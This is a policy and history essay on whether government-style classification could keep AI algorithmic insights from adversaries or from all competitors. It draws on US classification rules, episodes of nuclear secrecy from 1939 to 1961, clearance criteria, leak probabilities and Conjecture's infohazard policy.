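# Keeping AI knowledge from adversaries and keeping it from all competitors

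## Two aims of secrecy: denying enemies and slowing everyone

Governments classify information by marking it as secret and limiting it to approved people. They began doing this to keep weapons designs, codes and intelligence sources from hostile powers. More recently, researchers and policy writers have asked whether similar secrecy could cover knowledge of how to build artificial intelligence (AI). Private companies hold most of that knowledge, and one engineer could pass some of it to another in casual conversation.

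These writers want secrecy for different reasons. Some want to keep knowledge from hostile states while their own side uses it. Others want to keep it from anyone who would use it to build more capable AI sooner, including allies. This second group worries about acceleration, because the sooner more capable AI exists, the less time there is for safety work. In their view, even a well-run laboratory in an allied country can do harm simply by adopting a new technique.

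### How weapons classification works

Classification in the United States rests on executive orders, statutes and administrative directives (Congressional Research Service, 2026). The central text is the Obama administration's *Executive Order 13526* (2009). Under that order, an official with written authority to classify must judge that the information's release could reasonably be expected to damage national security, and must be able to identify or describe the damage. The information must also be owned by, produced by or for, or under the control of the government, and fall into one of eight categories, which include weapons systems, cryptology, and scientific or technological matters relating to national security.

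The official then classifies the information as Confidential if its release would cause damage, Secret if it would cause serious damage, or Top Secret if it would cause exceptionally grave damage. The document states the level, who classified it, the reason, and the date or event that ends the secrecy. Anyone who later summarizes the document has to copy these markings onto the summary.

To read any of this, a person needs a clearance (official approval after vetting), a signed nondisclosure agreement, and a need to know, meaning an official has determined that the person requires that specific information for a lawful government task. A Top Secret clearance alone does not entitle an aircraft engineer to read about submarines. For the most sensitive material, agencies add compartments, which are subdivisions of secret information open only to a named group. The order provides for one kind,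 the special access program, which a few senior officials may create when the threat to the information is exceptional and the ordinary rules would not protect it.

Nuclear information has its own category, Restricted Data, which automatically covers all data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of special nuclear material, and the use of that material to produce energy, unless officials have removed it from the category. According to the encyclopedia article *Restricted Data*, people have read "all data" to mean that such information is born classified, even if no government agency created it. Access requires both a clearance and a need to know, as the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission explains in *Classified information*. An Energy Department text, *Subject Area Indicators and Key Word List for Restricted Data*, traces these rules to a belief that nuclear weapons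 were so destructive that only extraordinary measures could "slow their spread". That aim is broader than denying weapons to one enemy, and nuclear secrecy did at times shut out allies.

Officials who classify documents can also grant or deny allies access to each one. Under the US Intelligence Community's *Application of Dissemination Controls*, the marking NOFORN ("not releasable to foreign nationals") keeps intelligence from every foreign government, including coalition partners, unless the originating agency consents. REL TO, followed by a list of countries, releases it to those countries. DISPLAY ONLY lets the listed countries view it without keeping a copy, and RELIDO leaves the decision to a designated disclosure officer. The guidance encourages recipients to seek wider release where the United States would benefit. Similarly, the Defense Department's *Not Releasable to Foreign Nationals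 (NOFORN)* advises staff to consider REL TO before using NOFORN on sensitive unclassified papers.

### The assumption behind the rules

All this assumes that the danger comes from an enemy having the knowledge, and that using it makes one's own side safer. This is clearest in the damage test. The Obama administration's order defined damage as harm to national defense or foreign relations from *unauthorized* disclosure, so an official applying the test doesn't have to consider harm from authorized use, such as when a cleared engineer builds what the document describes. The order also requires agency heads to make classified information available "to the maximum extent possible" to people who qualify for access.

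American AI policy follows the same pattern. The government wants its own side to have more of the technology sooner. In June 2026, President Trump directed the national security agencies to speed up their adoption of AI, as Edwards (2026) reported in *Trump Issues AI National Security Directive*.

Much of what an AI developer might want to hide is know-how rather than a weapon or finished product. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at RAND, an American policy research organization, calls this algorithmic insight. It defines the term as "novel techniques, methods, or design know-how" that make AI systems substantially better, for instance cheaper to run, more capable or easier to deploy. The definition covers ways of designing and training a model, improving it after the main training run, and running it more cheaply or getting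 better answers from it. It excludes chips, raw datasets, model weights (the learned numbers that make up a trained model) and general knowledge that is already public. A thief who learns a training method can apply it to every later model, given enough chips and skilled staff, whereas copying the weights yields only one working model.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case for denying such insights to an adversary in the 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. Aschenbrenner argued that American laboratories were leaking their key methods to China, and that stealing them would help China as much as having a computing cluster ten or more times larger. The proposed remedy follows the weapons model, with vetting, clearances and strict separation of projects. Perhaps only dozens of people at a laboratory need the implementation details of any one breakthrough.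 Aschenbrenner thinks security is worthwhile even if it slows American laboratories by a tenth, because keeping 90 percent of the progress as a national lead is better than losing the whole lead to theft.

There is also a safety argument for keeping a lead over adversaries. Aschenbrenner wrote that a lead of one or two years over China would give the United States a reasonable margin to make very advanced AI safe, whereas a lead of one or two months would mean a breakneck arms race with no such margin. Someone who cares a great deal about safety can therefore still want friendly laboratories to know more. But the argument works only if someone uses the lead for safety, and competition may keep domestic rivals who all hold the same secret from doing so.

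### Acceleration, and the people who worry about it

The concern about acceleration begins with that last problem. Suppose a laboratory with good intentions learns a better training method and builds a stronger model for the same money. Its competitors see the result and respond by spending more, releasing earlier or cutting a round of testing. This is a race, a contest in which each developer gains by finishing first and may cut safety work to do so. Even with no spy or hostile government involved, safety research that needs a certain number of years now has less time.

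In *Core views on AI safety* (2023), Anthropic, a leading AI developer, said that it generally did not publish work on making models more capable "because we do not wish to advance the rate of AI capabilities progress". It had also trained a first version of its model Claude in spring 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it to the public. One commenter under *Anthropic's Core Views on AI Safety*, on the discussion forum LessWrong, nonetheless thought that OpenAI and Anthropic, "the two ostensibly safety-minded orgs", were speeding up AI by racing each other.

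Anthropic also described a problem with taking the idea too far. Some dangers may appear only in large models, and some safety methods work only on them. If caution keeps the most careful developers far behind the frontier, the research that matters most to them also slows down.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that wants governments to halt progress towards AI smarter than people at every mental task, has set out this concern most fully. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose a treaty led by the United States and China that would cap the size of training runs and restrict research. They concede that restricting research is "normally a bad idea", but argue for it because better algorithms would keep improving AI even if computing power were capped. They also think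 a pause by one country would not be enough. If the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months.

A proposal to control only the riskiest findings falls between these positions. According to *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), governments and developers may need to limit publication of high-risk algorithmic secrets to prevent misuse by malicious actors. This concern is consistent with the weapons model, and it gives no reason to keep the findings from a friendly competitor with good security.

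*Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) rejects broad restrictions on ideas. It argues that regulators would struggle to know which ideas to restrict, that making researchers register possible breakthroughs would burden innovation, and that control over ideas invites abuse by the state. Broad restrictions would also probably fail. OpenAI disclosed little about how its reasoning model o1 worked, but the Chinese company DeepSeek matched it with R1 within a few months. The paper allows secrecy only in "extremely narrow and dangerous domains".

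Ideas also spread when researchers change jobs. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) reports that 47 percent of top AI researchers in 2022 had Chinese undergraduate backgrounds, and that turnover between organizations and countries is high. A nondisclosure agreement may stop a researcher from repeating a specific secret, but the researcher still takes general methods and work habits to the next job.

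How much damage this does depends on the aim. o1 is only one case, and OpenAI had already shown the model to the public, which told everyone that the approach worked. But if secrets typically last only a few months, secrecy can still preserve a lead over China as long as new secrets arrive faster than old ones leak. It cannot make the whole field wait for decades, which Scher and colleagues are prepared to do. Similarly, *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) expects cheaper models that trail the frontier to catch up in the long run as long as *some* algorithmic progress spreads through the industry, though innovations that a leading company keeps to itself could slow them substantially.

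### What each audience would learn

Applied strictly, the two aims would keep AI knowledge from very different groups of people. In the table, "safety knowledge" means methods for making AI systems safe or showing that they are safe, not methods for making them more capable.

| Audience | Denial to adversaries | Denial to all competitors |
|---|---|---|
| Hostile states | Nothing about the method | Nothing about the method; safety knowledge where it does not reveal the method |
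| Allied states and their laboratories | The method, if a release marking names their country | As for hostile states |
| Domestic rivals | The method, for cleared staff with a need to know | As for hostile states |
| Safety-minded developers | The method, on the same terms as any other friendly laboratory | Safety knowledge; the method only if they will not use it to build more capable AI |

The right-hand column is nearly uniform because its entries depend on what the recipient would do with the method, not on the recipient's nationality. Safety and capability research overlap, though the column treats them as separate. Anthropic counts reinforcement learning from human feedback, a technique for training models on people's judgments of their answers, as safety research. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list the same technique among the algorithmic insights that can greatly improve a model's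 capabilities. A laboratory that shared it as safety knowledge would also help its competitors build better products.

### One method under both aims

Suppose an American laboratory finds a way to halve the computing power needed to train a model of a given ability. That would be equal to about eight months of average algorithmic progress. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report that, across language models evaluated from 2012 to 2023, better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a fixed level of performance about every eight months, roughly a threefold gain each year. Developers were also buying more chips, and the computing power used to train frontier models grew about fivefold a year. Together, the two trends raise effective compute (computing power adjusted for the efficiency of the algorithms) about fifteenfold a year, doubling it around every three months.

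When the aim is to deny the method to adversaries, the government gains control of it, marks it Secret and releases it to a few allies. Cleared engineers at, say, five American laboratories use it. If a hostile state never learns of it, the American lead in effective compute grows by a factor of two, which is a complete success by the standards of weapons secrecy.

The same five laboratories can still accelerate AI development even though none has gained on the others. One of them could use the method to train the same model as before at half the cost and spend the savings on safety testing, but it would then fall behind any that trained a stronger model instead. If all five choose the stronger model, and the method's gains add to the usual trend, frontier capabilities arrive about three months sooner, even with perfect security against foreign spies.

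If the aim is to deny knowledge to all competitors, the discoverer tells none of the other four. Officials could not lawfully use classification for this as the rules stand, because the Obama administration's order forbids classifying information to restrain competition. The discoverer still has the method, and if it trains a stronger model and releases it, the others will know that something has changed and start looking for it. Secrecy therefore slows the whole field only if the discoverer also holds back from using the method, which weapons laboratories don't have to do with their own secrets.

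For this reason Scher and colleagues pair their ban on sharing with a ban on use. Their draft treaty restricts improvements in training that would "dramatically reduce the computational resources required" to build very advanced systems. A technical body would sort restricted research into work that governments must monitor and work that nobody may do, publish or teach. That body would also decide whether halving the computation required counts as dramatic. Such improvements matter because they would weaken the treaty's other limits. The treaty forbids training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> operations. After a halving, a run at that limit would achieve what once took twice as many operations, so negotiators would have to cut the limit to 5 × 10<sup>23</sup> to hold capability where it was. They would also have to halve the largest group of chips that owners could keep outside monitored facilities,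 from the equivalent of 16 of Nvidia's H100 processors to eight.

A real method also might not cut everyone's computing needs in half. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* cites evidence that much algorithmic progress depends on scale, with larger efficiency gains for models trained with more computing power. If the new method works that way, leaking it to a university with a few dozen chips would speed up AI development very little, while briefing the largest domestic rival would speed it up a great deal. Under the weapons model, that rival, once cleared, would be one of the safest parties to tell.

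Brass-Gershovich and colleagues take no position on which insights developers should share. They call it "highly contested" whether it is better to spread broad improvements in AI or to control access to them, and say the answer might change as beneficial or dangerous capabilities emerge. The tools available to anyone who decides to slow the whole field come from weapons secrecy: markings, vetting, need-to-know rules, compartments, release lists for allies, and a legal category that can cover private discoveries. Which of these tools depend on the people kept out being enemies?

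## When nuclear secrecy shut out allies and commercial rivals

Between 1939 and 1961, American scientists and officials kept nuclear knowledge from Britain, Canada, Brazil and private companies at home, although people often describe nuclear secrecy as a defense against Germany and later the Soviet Union. Denying AI knowledge to all competitors would also mean shutting out allies and domestic companies, so it matters why the Americans did this and whether it worked.

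### Szilard's campaign, 1939–1940

In 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard, a Hungarian refugee from the Nazis, realized that if a neutron striking an atom could release two more, a chain reaction might follow, which could make possible bombs thousands of times more powerful than ordinary ones. The historian Spencer Weart recounted in *Scientists with a secret* (1976) that Szilard patented the idea and persuaded the British government to keep the patent secret. In 1935 Szilard proposed that physicists share dangerous results only with colleagues in England, America and perhaps one or two other countries. Leading British physicists thought his chain reaction unworkable and suspected that he wanted to make money from the patent.

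The discovery of fission, the splitting of uranium atoms, made the question urgent. On 2 February 1939 Szilard wrote from New York to Frédéric Joliot (later Joliot-Curie), who led a nuclear research group in Paris. He warned that if fission released more than one neutron, someone might build bombs that would be dangerous in anyone's hands, especially those of certain governments. Szilard recalled in *The Intellectual Migration* that he wanted physicists in England, France and America to discuss the matter privately and publish nothing if they found such neutrons. Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, had already answered the idea with "Nuts!" Two days after Szilard's letter, Fermi wrote to Joliot about his own fission work without mentioning secrecy, so the French group learned mainly that it had competition.

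Joliot's team published the existence of the neutrons in March. The Columbia group had found them too, but Fermi reluctantly joined Szilard and another refugee physicist, Edward Teller, in delaying the American papers. On 31 March, Szilard and a colleague cabled Paris with a more practical plan. Physicists would still send papers to journals, to establish who had made each discovery first, but the journals would delay printing them. Meanwhile, the physicists would send manuscripts to cooperating laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark. Two prominent British physicists agreed to support the plan, and a competing group in Washington and the editor of the main American physics journal promised to cooperate.

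Joliot refused. Weart gives several reasons, which his team later recalled:

- Joliot believed in open science across borders.
- The team doubted that everyone would keep to an unprecedented pact, especially one that two refugees with no official standing were promoting. Whoever broke it would get the credit.
- Without that credit, the French might not get money for nuclear power, which they thought much closer than a bomb.
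- They expected copies of the manuscripts to reach Germany and the Soviet Union anyway.
- An American news release had wrongly suggested that a Washington group had already published their main result.

On 22 April the French published an estimate of three to four neutrons per fission, which convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was a real possibility. Scientists in Britain and Germany alerted their governments, which began official research.

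Szilard had more success a year later. In spring 1940, Fermi and a student found that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, so it could be used to slow neutrons in a reactor. The senior physicist at Columbia asked Fermi to keep the measurement secret. German scientists then made their own measurement, got it wrong, and turned to heavy water, which they never had enough of. That June another physicist, Gregory Breit, began writing to journal editors, and within weeks a committee of physicists was screening American fission papers. It passed the sensitive ones to a limited number of researchers and promised the authors eventual publication with the original date. The official history, *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, describes the arrangement as purely voluntary. Szilard had also suggested extra pay for young physicists, who needed publications to build their reputations.

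How much this delayed Germany is uncertain. In *New report* (2015), a summary of a study of Szilard, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute judged that his efforts probably slowed the German project in expectation, but may have made little difference because the Germans were far behind for unrelated reasons. The secrecy also misdirected allies. According to Weart, French scientists who escaped to England in 1940 kept working with heavy water, and the British followed their lead, though seeing the Columbia measurement could have led both to a different approach.

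### Britain and the Quebec Agreement

Britain had helped push the United States into serious work on the bomb, and the two countries exchanged scientific results freely until late 1942. When the American project moved from research to building factories, James Conant, one of its senior scientific administrators, argued for cutting the British off. Wellerstein (2012) reproduces his case in *Conant on the Role of the British in the Manhattan Project*. Conant reasoned that allies should share military secrets only to help win the current war, and that Britain had no plans to produce bomb material during it. He also argued that restricting the information to Americans would make secrecy easier to control.

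The committee overseeing the project gave President Roosevelt three options that December: stop all exchange, share everything, or share only what the recipient could use now. It recommended the last in a report that the National Security Archive at George Washington University has published. The United States and Britain would share information fully on gaseous diffusion, a way of enriching uranium that the British were also developing. The British would get scientific results but no plant designs for plutonium and heavy water, and nothing on bomb design. The committee expected that even a complete break would slow the program only slightly.

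Commercial motives also played a part. Wellerstein writes that Conant and Vannevar Bush, who chaired the committee, suspected Britain of wanting the technology for scientific and commercial prestige after the war. According to the International Churchill Society (2013), Roosevelt's adviser Harry Hopkins told the British ambassador that American officials who would return to big business after the war were eager to keep control of commercial atomic energy. Winston Churchill complained in a telegram to Hopkins (State Department records, 1943) that the Americans wanted to know about British experiments but refused to share any information about their own.

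Roosevelt and Churchill settled the dispute that August with the *Quebec Agreement* (1943). Each promised not to tell third parties about the project without the other's consent. They restored full exchange on research between people working on the same part of the problem, but left exchange on large plants to "ad hoc arrangements". In the fourth clause, Churchill disclaimed any interest in postwar industrial and commercial benefits beyond what the American president considered fair, on the stated grounds that the United States was carrying most of the cost of production.

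General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, used the wording about plants to keep withholding engineering know-how, as his biographer Robert Norris explained in a comment on Wellerstein's article. British scientists worked at the Los Alamos bomb laboratory but hardly ever saw the plutonium factory at Hanford. The restrictions did little to delay Britain during the war because it wasn't building its own plants then. Wellerstein adds that Conant was right to worry about leaks, since Klaus Fuchs, a member of the British delegation, became the most significant of the wartime atomic spies. But the delegation, including Fuchs, also made major contributions to the bomb.

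### The break of 1946 and its repair

Roosevelt and Churchill agreed in 1944 that full military and commercial collaboration should continue after Japan's defeat. In November 1945 their successors, Harry Truman and Clement Attlee, signed a memorandum with Canada calling for "full and effective cooperation". Then Britain announced that it would build large reactors to make plutonium. According to *Background Information re United States-United Kingdom Atomic Energy Relations*, a paper by the State Department official Arneson, the Americans hesitated to help build such reactors in a country so exposed to attack in a future war. They also feared that a new agreement, which they might have to register with the United Nations, would disrupt talks there on international control.

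Attlee replied that Britain had given up atomic projects at home during the war and was now entitled to information that would speed up its own program. Truman answered that the promise of cooperation covered only basic science. In August 1946 Congress passed the Atomic Energy Act, which created the category of Restricted Data and made no exception for allies. Britain and the United States later agreed to exchange information in nine areas, but the Americans shared less than Britain wanted, and Arneson called the act the "inhibiting factor".

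Britain could bargain with uranium ore. Under a temporary July 1946 deal, Britain and the United States split new ore equally, so it piled up in Britain while the American program ran short. The January 1948 settlement that opened the nine areas also gave the United States most of the ore. Later that year, an American official raised the alarm over the "discovery" that Britain was working on weapons and designing reactors for plutonium. In *British Plutonium Production*, Bush told the secretary of defense that the British had not broken the agreement.

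Britain tested its first bomb in October 1952, three years after the Soviet Union, whose spies had taken American secrets. The United States' refusal to share nuclear secrets with its ally probably delayed the British bomb, though it's hard to know by how much, because Britain also had to pay for its plants out of a weak postwar economy. It did have the advantage of scientists who had worked at Los Alamos.

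The United States did not fully resume sharing nuclear weapons information with Britain until 1958, after Britain had tested a hydrogen bomb. Congress changed the law that year to allow sharing weapon designs with an ally that had already made substantial progress on its own. By then, secrecy could no longer prevent Britain from becoming a nuclear power, and sharing saved both countries from paying for the same work twice.

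### Asking allies to classify the centrifuge

Around 1960, American officials were trying to keep the gas centrifuge secret, although other countries knew as much about it as they did. The centrifuge spins uranium gas so fast that heavier atoms move outward, which helps separate the lighter uranium-235 that bombs require. It was much cheaper to run than gaseous diffusion. Burr (2015), in *The Gas Centrifuge Secret*, cites an estimate that a small plant would need four megawatts of power, compared with hundreds or thousands for diffusion, and could be easy to hide. Union Carbide, a contractor, thought that an industrial country such as Sweden could produce bomb material in about five years, and that a country with little industry could do so in about eight with outside help. In the Atomic Energy Commission's *Control of and Cooperation in Gas Centrifuge Research and Development Technology*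 (1960), officials warned that production plants might soon be within reach of 20 to 30 countries.

The commission, which ran the American nuclear program, had enemies such as China in mind. But its chairman, John McCone, told a congressional committee that "it isn't the Soviets we're worried about" and named Japan, Israel, Egypt and Argentina as possible problems. The Soviet Union already had the centrifuge, and one senator asked how secret it could really be. McCone conceded that control might be almost impossible but thought it was worth trying.

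In 1954 Brazil tried to buy three small centrifuges from a firm in occupied West Germany, but the State Department had the occupation authorities block the sale, calling Brazilian access "contrary to U.S. interests". Brazil got the machines from West Germany a few years later, and by 1960 American officials considered them slightly obsolete.

Now the commission needed the West German and Dutch governments to hide their own scientists' work. An American team visited both countries and Britain in July 1960 and argued that open research would help more states get the bomb. All three governments accepted this argument, though the British pointed out that a country might already be able to build inefficient machines from published work. The Germans worried that secrecy would look like a hidden weapons program. They also couldn't legally classify information that the British or Dutch left open.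 After embarrassing press leaks, West Germany announced its decision in October 1960, and the Netherlands followed in early 1961. Burr calls the result an informal "gentlemen's agreement".

Arthur Hartman, at the State Department, warned that German industry might suspect the United States of protecting its monopoly on reactor fuel. The suspicion had some basis, since McCone thought that flooding the market with cheap American fuel would discourage new producers. The commission also intended to continue its own work. In a paper from its files, published by the National Security Archive (2022), staff proposed a centrifuge program mainly to keep American leadership in the field, since they foresaw no need for extra production. They wanted the program classified because the method could help more countries become nuclear powers.

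This secrecy may have delayed the spread of nuclear weapons by some years. In the 1970s the Pakistani metallurgist A. Q. Khan stole centrifuge technology from the Netherlands, and his network later supplied Iran. According to Nextgov's *Expert* (2014), the physicist Scott Kemp examined 21 centrifuge programs and found that lack of access to technology had once held countries back but stopped doing so in the 1970s and 1980s. Kemp (2014), in *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes*, argues that developing countries may now have the technical ability they need. Secrecy alone doesn't explain the delay, because export controls were also in place throughout and many capable countries never wanted a bomb.

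### American companies and two rival laboratories

At home, the Atomic Energy Act of 1954 opened nuclear power to private business and let companies apply to see Restricted Data useful for civilian work if their employees got clearances. A review in the Los Angeles Review of Books of *Restricted Data*, Wellerstein's history of nuclear secrecy, describes the Atomic Energy Commission as an oppressive bureaucracy of secrecy that was also overzealous about a free market in atomic energy.

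General Electric and Dow Chemical wanted to develop the centrifuge without classification, Burr reports. Wilhelm Groth, a leading German centrifuge scientist, told American officials that he preferred ordinary industrial secrecy because state secrecy would discourage research and investment. The commission classified the work anyway. By the end of 1966, no more than about 600 Americans had held clearances for centrifuge information, compared with 20,000 for gaseous diffusion and roughly half a million for nuclear weapons. The commission shut out other companies because it feared foreign bomb-makers, even if nobody doubted the companies' loyalty. Hartman had objected that classification could hold back the technology's development.

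The government funded competition in weapons design inside the secrecy system. Los Alamos had built the first atomic bombs, but in 1952 the commission opened a second weapons laboratory at Livermore, California, after Teller and the physicist Ernest Lawrence argued that Los Alamos was moving too slowly on the hydrogen bomb. The two laboratories competed for money, test time and the right to design each new warhead. In 1956, Teller promised the Navy a one-megaton warhead light enough for a submarine missile, while Los Alamos thought half a megaton was more realistic. The Navy chose Livermore, and its Polaris missiles went to sea in 1960.

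Secrecy didn't keep Los Alamos and Livermore from learning each other's main ideas. Livermore started with the basic hydrogen bomb design that Edward Teller and Stanislaw Ulam had worked out at Los Alamos in 1951. The laboratories used the same test sites, exchanged test results and reviewed each other's designs. Scientists at both had the clearances to do this, although need-to-know rules still applied to individual projects. This arrangement kept the information from outsiders while giving each laboratory a well-informed rival. The government had opened Livermore to create that rivalry because it wanted better weapons sooner.

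### Did anyone try to slow the whole field?

In all these cases after 1940, the people imposing secrecy kept developing nuclear technology themselves. They shut out allies to prevent leaks, to protect commercial advantage or to keep more countries from getting the bomb. The centrifuge agreement comes closest to secrecy against everyone, since it covered friendly and hostile countries alike, but it aimed to limit the number of states with nuclear weapons. The United States already had thousands of them and kept improving its own centrifuges, so the agreement could succeed without slowing the most advanced program.

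Szilard's campaign is a better candidate. He began it before any government had a bomb project, and he feared the weapon itself as well as Hitler. The plan of March 1939 also asked friendly scientists to make a real sacrifice by holding back publication for as long as it took physicists to be sure that no harm would follow. If every laboratory had stopped experimenting as well, the bomb would have come later for everyone.

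But Szilard didn't ask anyone to stop experimenting. He had pressed for the neutron experiments at Columbia and took part in them. When Joliot published first, Szilard argued that Columbia should still withhold its results, because the Americans would know the French results but the French wouldn't know the American ones. He expected that disadvantage to bring Joliot into the pact. Later in 1939, he and Albert Einstein warned Roosevelt that a bomb was feasible, which led to the first government committee on uranium. In February 1940 he withheld a paper showing that a reactor would probably work, and he kept trying to build one.

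The list of people who would receive the manuscripts also suggests that Szilard was not trying to slow everyone. In a draft letter to his institute in Copenhagen, which Weart quotes, Bohr described the scheme as cooperation among laboratories "outside the dictatorship countries". Under it, the French would still have sent their neutron count to Columbia, and British physicists would still have had reason to warn their government, but the Germans would have had to find the number themselves. Szilard wanted to delay the Germans and keep his own side moving, and two of the groups that would have shared the manuscripts, at Columbia and in Paris, were already working towards a reactor.

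## Who is let in: clearances, compartments and the wish to build

The officials who vetted scientists for Los Alamos and Livermore had no reason to turn away people who were eager to build. American officials still vet people in much the same way, so clearances are of little use to anyone who wants to slow AI down.

### What clearance investigators look for

Officials decide who gets a clearance by applying the *National Security Adjudicative Guidelines*, issued by the Director of National Intelligence as Security Executive Agent, the head of clearance policy. The guidelines took effect in June 2017 and cover government employees, military personnel, contractors, consultants and grant holders. The Department of Energy applies them to people who need access to classified matter or special nuclear material.

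Adjudicators, the officials who decide whether to grant a clearance, consider 13 subjects and weigh all the reliable information they have about a person's past and present. They must resolve any doubt in favor of national security, though they can sometimes grant a clearance with conditions, such as extra monitoring.

Applicants must be "unquestionably loyal to the United States". There is no positive test for allegiance, so adjudicators look for warning signs, such as support for espionage or terrorism, or putting another country's interests above American ones. They also consider an applicant's foreign relatives, friends, business partners and property, in case these divide the applicant's loyalties or let a foreign government apply pressure. They take into account which country is involved, especially if its government has a record of targeting Americans for secrets. A second citizenship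 does not by itself rule anyone out.

Most of the other subjects concern whether someone might take a bribe, give in to blackmail or be careless. Heavy debts might tempt a person to sell secrets, and unexplained wealth might mean they already have. Adjudicators also look at drinking, drug use, crime, mental health, sexual behavior that could expose someone to blackmail, and past mishandling of protected information. Drug use was the government's stated concern in a 2026 case before DOHA, the Defense Department's office for clearance hearings and appeals. Checks continue after a person gets a clearance. DCSA (2026), the Defense Department agency that vets contractors' staff, has stopped requiring periodic reinvestigations and now asks everyone to update a questionnaire every five years.

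A few of the criteria concern commercial behavior. Adjudicators can hold it against applicants if they released an employer's proprietary information or broke a written commitment to an employer. They can also object to outside work for any organization, including an American one, that analyzes or publishes material on protected technology, so a second job at a rival AI laboratory might cause trouble. The stated concern is that outside work could conflict with security duties and make unauthorized disclosure more likely, and the criteria do not cover what the applicant would build with the information.

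An engineer with no debts or foreign ties who hopes to build the world's most capable AI by next year should easily pass a clearance check, while a cautious researcher who would refuse to use a dangerous method might fail for having parents in Shanghai.

Similarly, an American contractor needs a facility clearance to hold classified information. The clearance depends on a legitimate government need, a record of lawful conduct, cleared senior managers, and limits on foreign ownership or influence. Wanting to beat other American companies does not count against a contractor, and the government often hires contractors because it wants the work done sooner.

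In at least one case, officials did consider whether a person wanted to build a weapon, but they objected to his reluctance. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who led Los Alamos during the war, later opposed a crash program to build the hydrogen bomb. In 1954 a review board called his conduct on the matter "disturbing". The Atomic Energy Commission then refused to restore his clearance, though it cited his character and associations rather than his opinions about the bomb. The Energy Department voided that decision in 2022.

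### Two risks of telling someone

A person who learns a secret may leak it or act on it. When the aim is to keep knowledge from adversaries, officials worry mainly about leaks, because the people they let in are meant to use the information. When the aim is to keep it from all competitors, both are risks.

If each of *n* people independently keeps a secret with probability *p*, the chance that nobody leaks it is *p*<sup>n</sup>. With 50 people, that chance is about 61 percent if each is 99 percent reliable, and about 8 percent if each is 95 percent reliable. Conjecture, a small AI safety company in London, did the same calculation for 30 people in its *Internal Infohazard Policy* (2022). It found a 74 percent chance that nobody leaks if each person is 99 percent reliable, 21 percent if each is 95 percent reliable, and 4 percent if each is 90 percent reliable. Conjecture concluded that secrets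 shared with the whole company would get out.

The odds get worse over time. If each person has a 99 percent chance of keeping the secret for a year, 50 people have only about an 8 percent chance of keeping it for five years. Assuming again that each person's reliability is independent of the others', the roughly 600 Americans cleared for centrifuge information would each have needed to be more than 99.9 percent reliable to have a 61 percent chance of keeping the secret.

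The calculation is too pessimistic because it counts every leak as a complete failure. A thief without enough chips and skilled engineers can't use a stolen training recipe, although Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that the thief could sell it to someone better equipped.

The more developers are told, the more likely it is that at least one will use the knowledge. If each of *n* developers independently uses it with probability *q*, the chance that at least one does is 1 − (1 − *q*)<sup>*n*</sup>. When *q* is 10 percent, that chance is 10 percent for one developer, 41 percent for five and 65 percent for ten. Ten percent is an optimistic figure for companies that compete to release the best model. If *q* is 50 percent, the chance that at least one of five developers uses the knowledge is 97 percent.

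Suppose that five laboratories each tell ten people about a dangerous training method, that each person has a 99 percent chance of keeping it secret, and that each laboratory has a 10 percent chance of using it. A government that only wants to keep the method from adversaries has a 61 percent chance of success. Someone who wants nobody to use it also needs all five laboratories to refrain, and the chance of that is 59 percent. If the two risks are independent, the chance of avoiding both is about 36 percent. Better vetting for loyalty could reduce the risk of a leak, but not the risk that a laboratory uses the method itself.

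### The unilateralist's curse

Even developers who care only about the common good face the second problem. Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg, then philosophers at Oxford, described it in *The Unilateralist's Curse* (2016). They considered groups in which any one member can take an action that affects everybody, and each member estimates whether the action would do good. Some will overestimate its value and others will underestimate it. If everyone acts on their own estimate, the most optimistic member decides for the whole group, and a larger group is more likely to include someone optimistic enough to act when they shouldn't.

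The figure of 10 percent could come from honest mistakes of this kind. Suppose that using a new method would do harm, and that developers' estimates of its value follow a bell curve centered on the true value. If the harm is 1.28 times the standard deviation of those estimates, each developer has about a 10 percent chance of wrongly concluding that the method would do good. With ten such developers, there is a better than even chance that at least one will make this mistake.

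In one of the philosophers' examples, scientists accidentally create an airborne form of HIV. Most of them think publishing would be too dangerous, but one disagrees and mentions the discovery at a conference. Joliot's decision to publish in 1939 was similar, though he also wanted credit and funding and wasn't just judging the public good differently. AI companies can misjudge the risks and can also profit from going ahead.

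All of this assumes that the developers judge independently. If all ten share the same information and always reach the same conclusion, the chance that anyone goes ahead is 10 percent, the same as for a single developer. Real cases probably fall in between. If the ten are equally likely to all reach the same conclusion or to judge independently, the chance that at least one goes ahead is about 38 percent.

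However, correlated judgments make it more likely that many developers go ahead together. On average, one of the ten goes ahead whether their judgments are independent or identical, but if they are identical, there is a 10 percent chance that all ten do. Ten laboratories using a dangerous method would cause a much more intense race than one would. Competition can also make one laboratory's decision depend on another's, if a laboratory that would have held back changes its mind when a rival starts.

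Bostrom and his coauthors propose several ways to avoid the curse. People can discuss their evidence before anyone acts, treat others' restraint as a sign that their own estimate may be too high, or defer to a vote or an authority. Need-to-know rules can hinder the first two. A researcher who isn't allowed to discuss a finding with someone at another laboratory can't learn that five other people considered using it and decided not to.

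### Rules for friendly developers

Some AI safety organizations have written secrecy rules with friendly developers in mind. Conjecture's policy of July 2022 is the most detailed. It covers information that could speed up the development of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with broad, roughly human-level abilities. Conjecture wanted to keep this information "away from anyone", not only from companies able to use it, because each additional person who knows it could spread it.

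Conjecture divided its projects into three levels:

- Only people on a written list may know about a secret project. Staff may discuss it with nobody else unless the group has agreed in writing that a particular fact is safe to share.
- Members of named groups may know about a private project. A group could be all of Conjecture, or Conjecture and another safety organization.
- Anyone may know about a public project, though staff should still use discretion.

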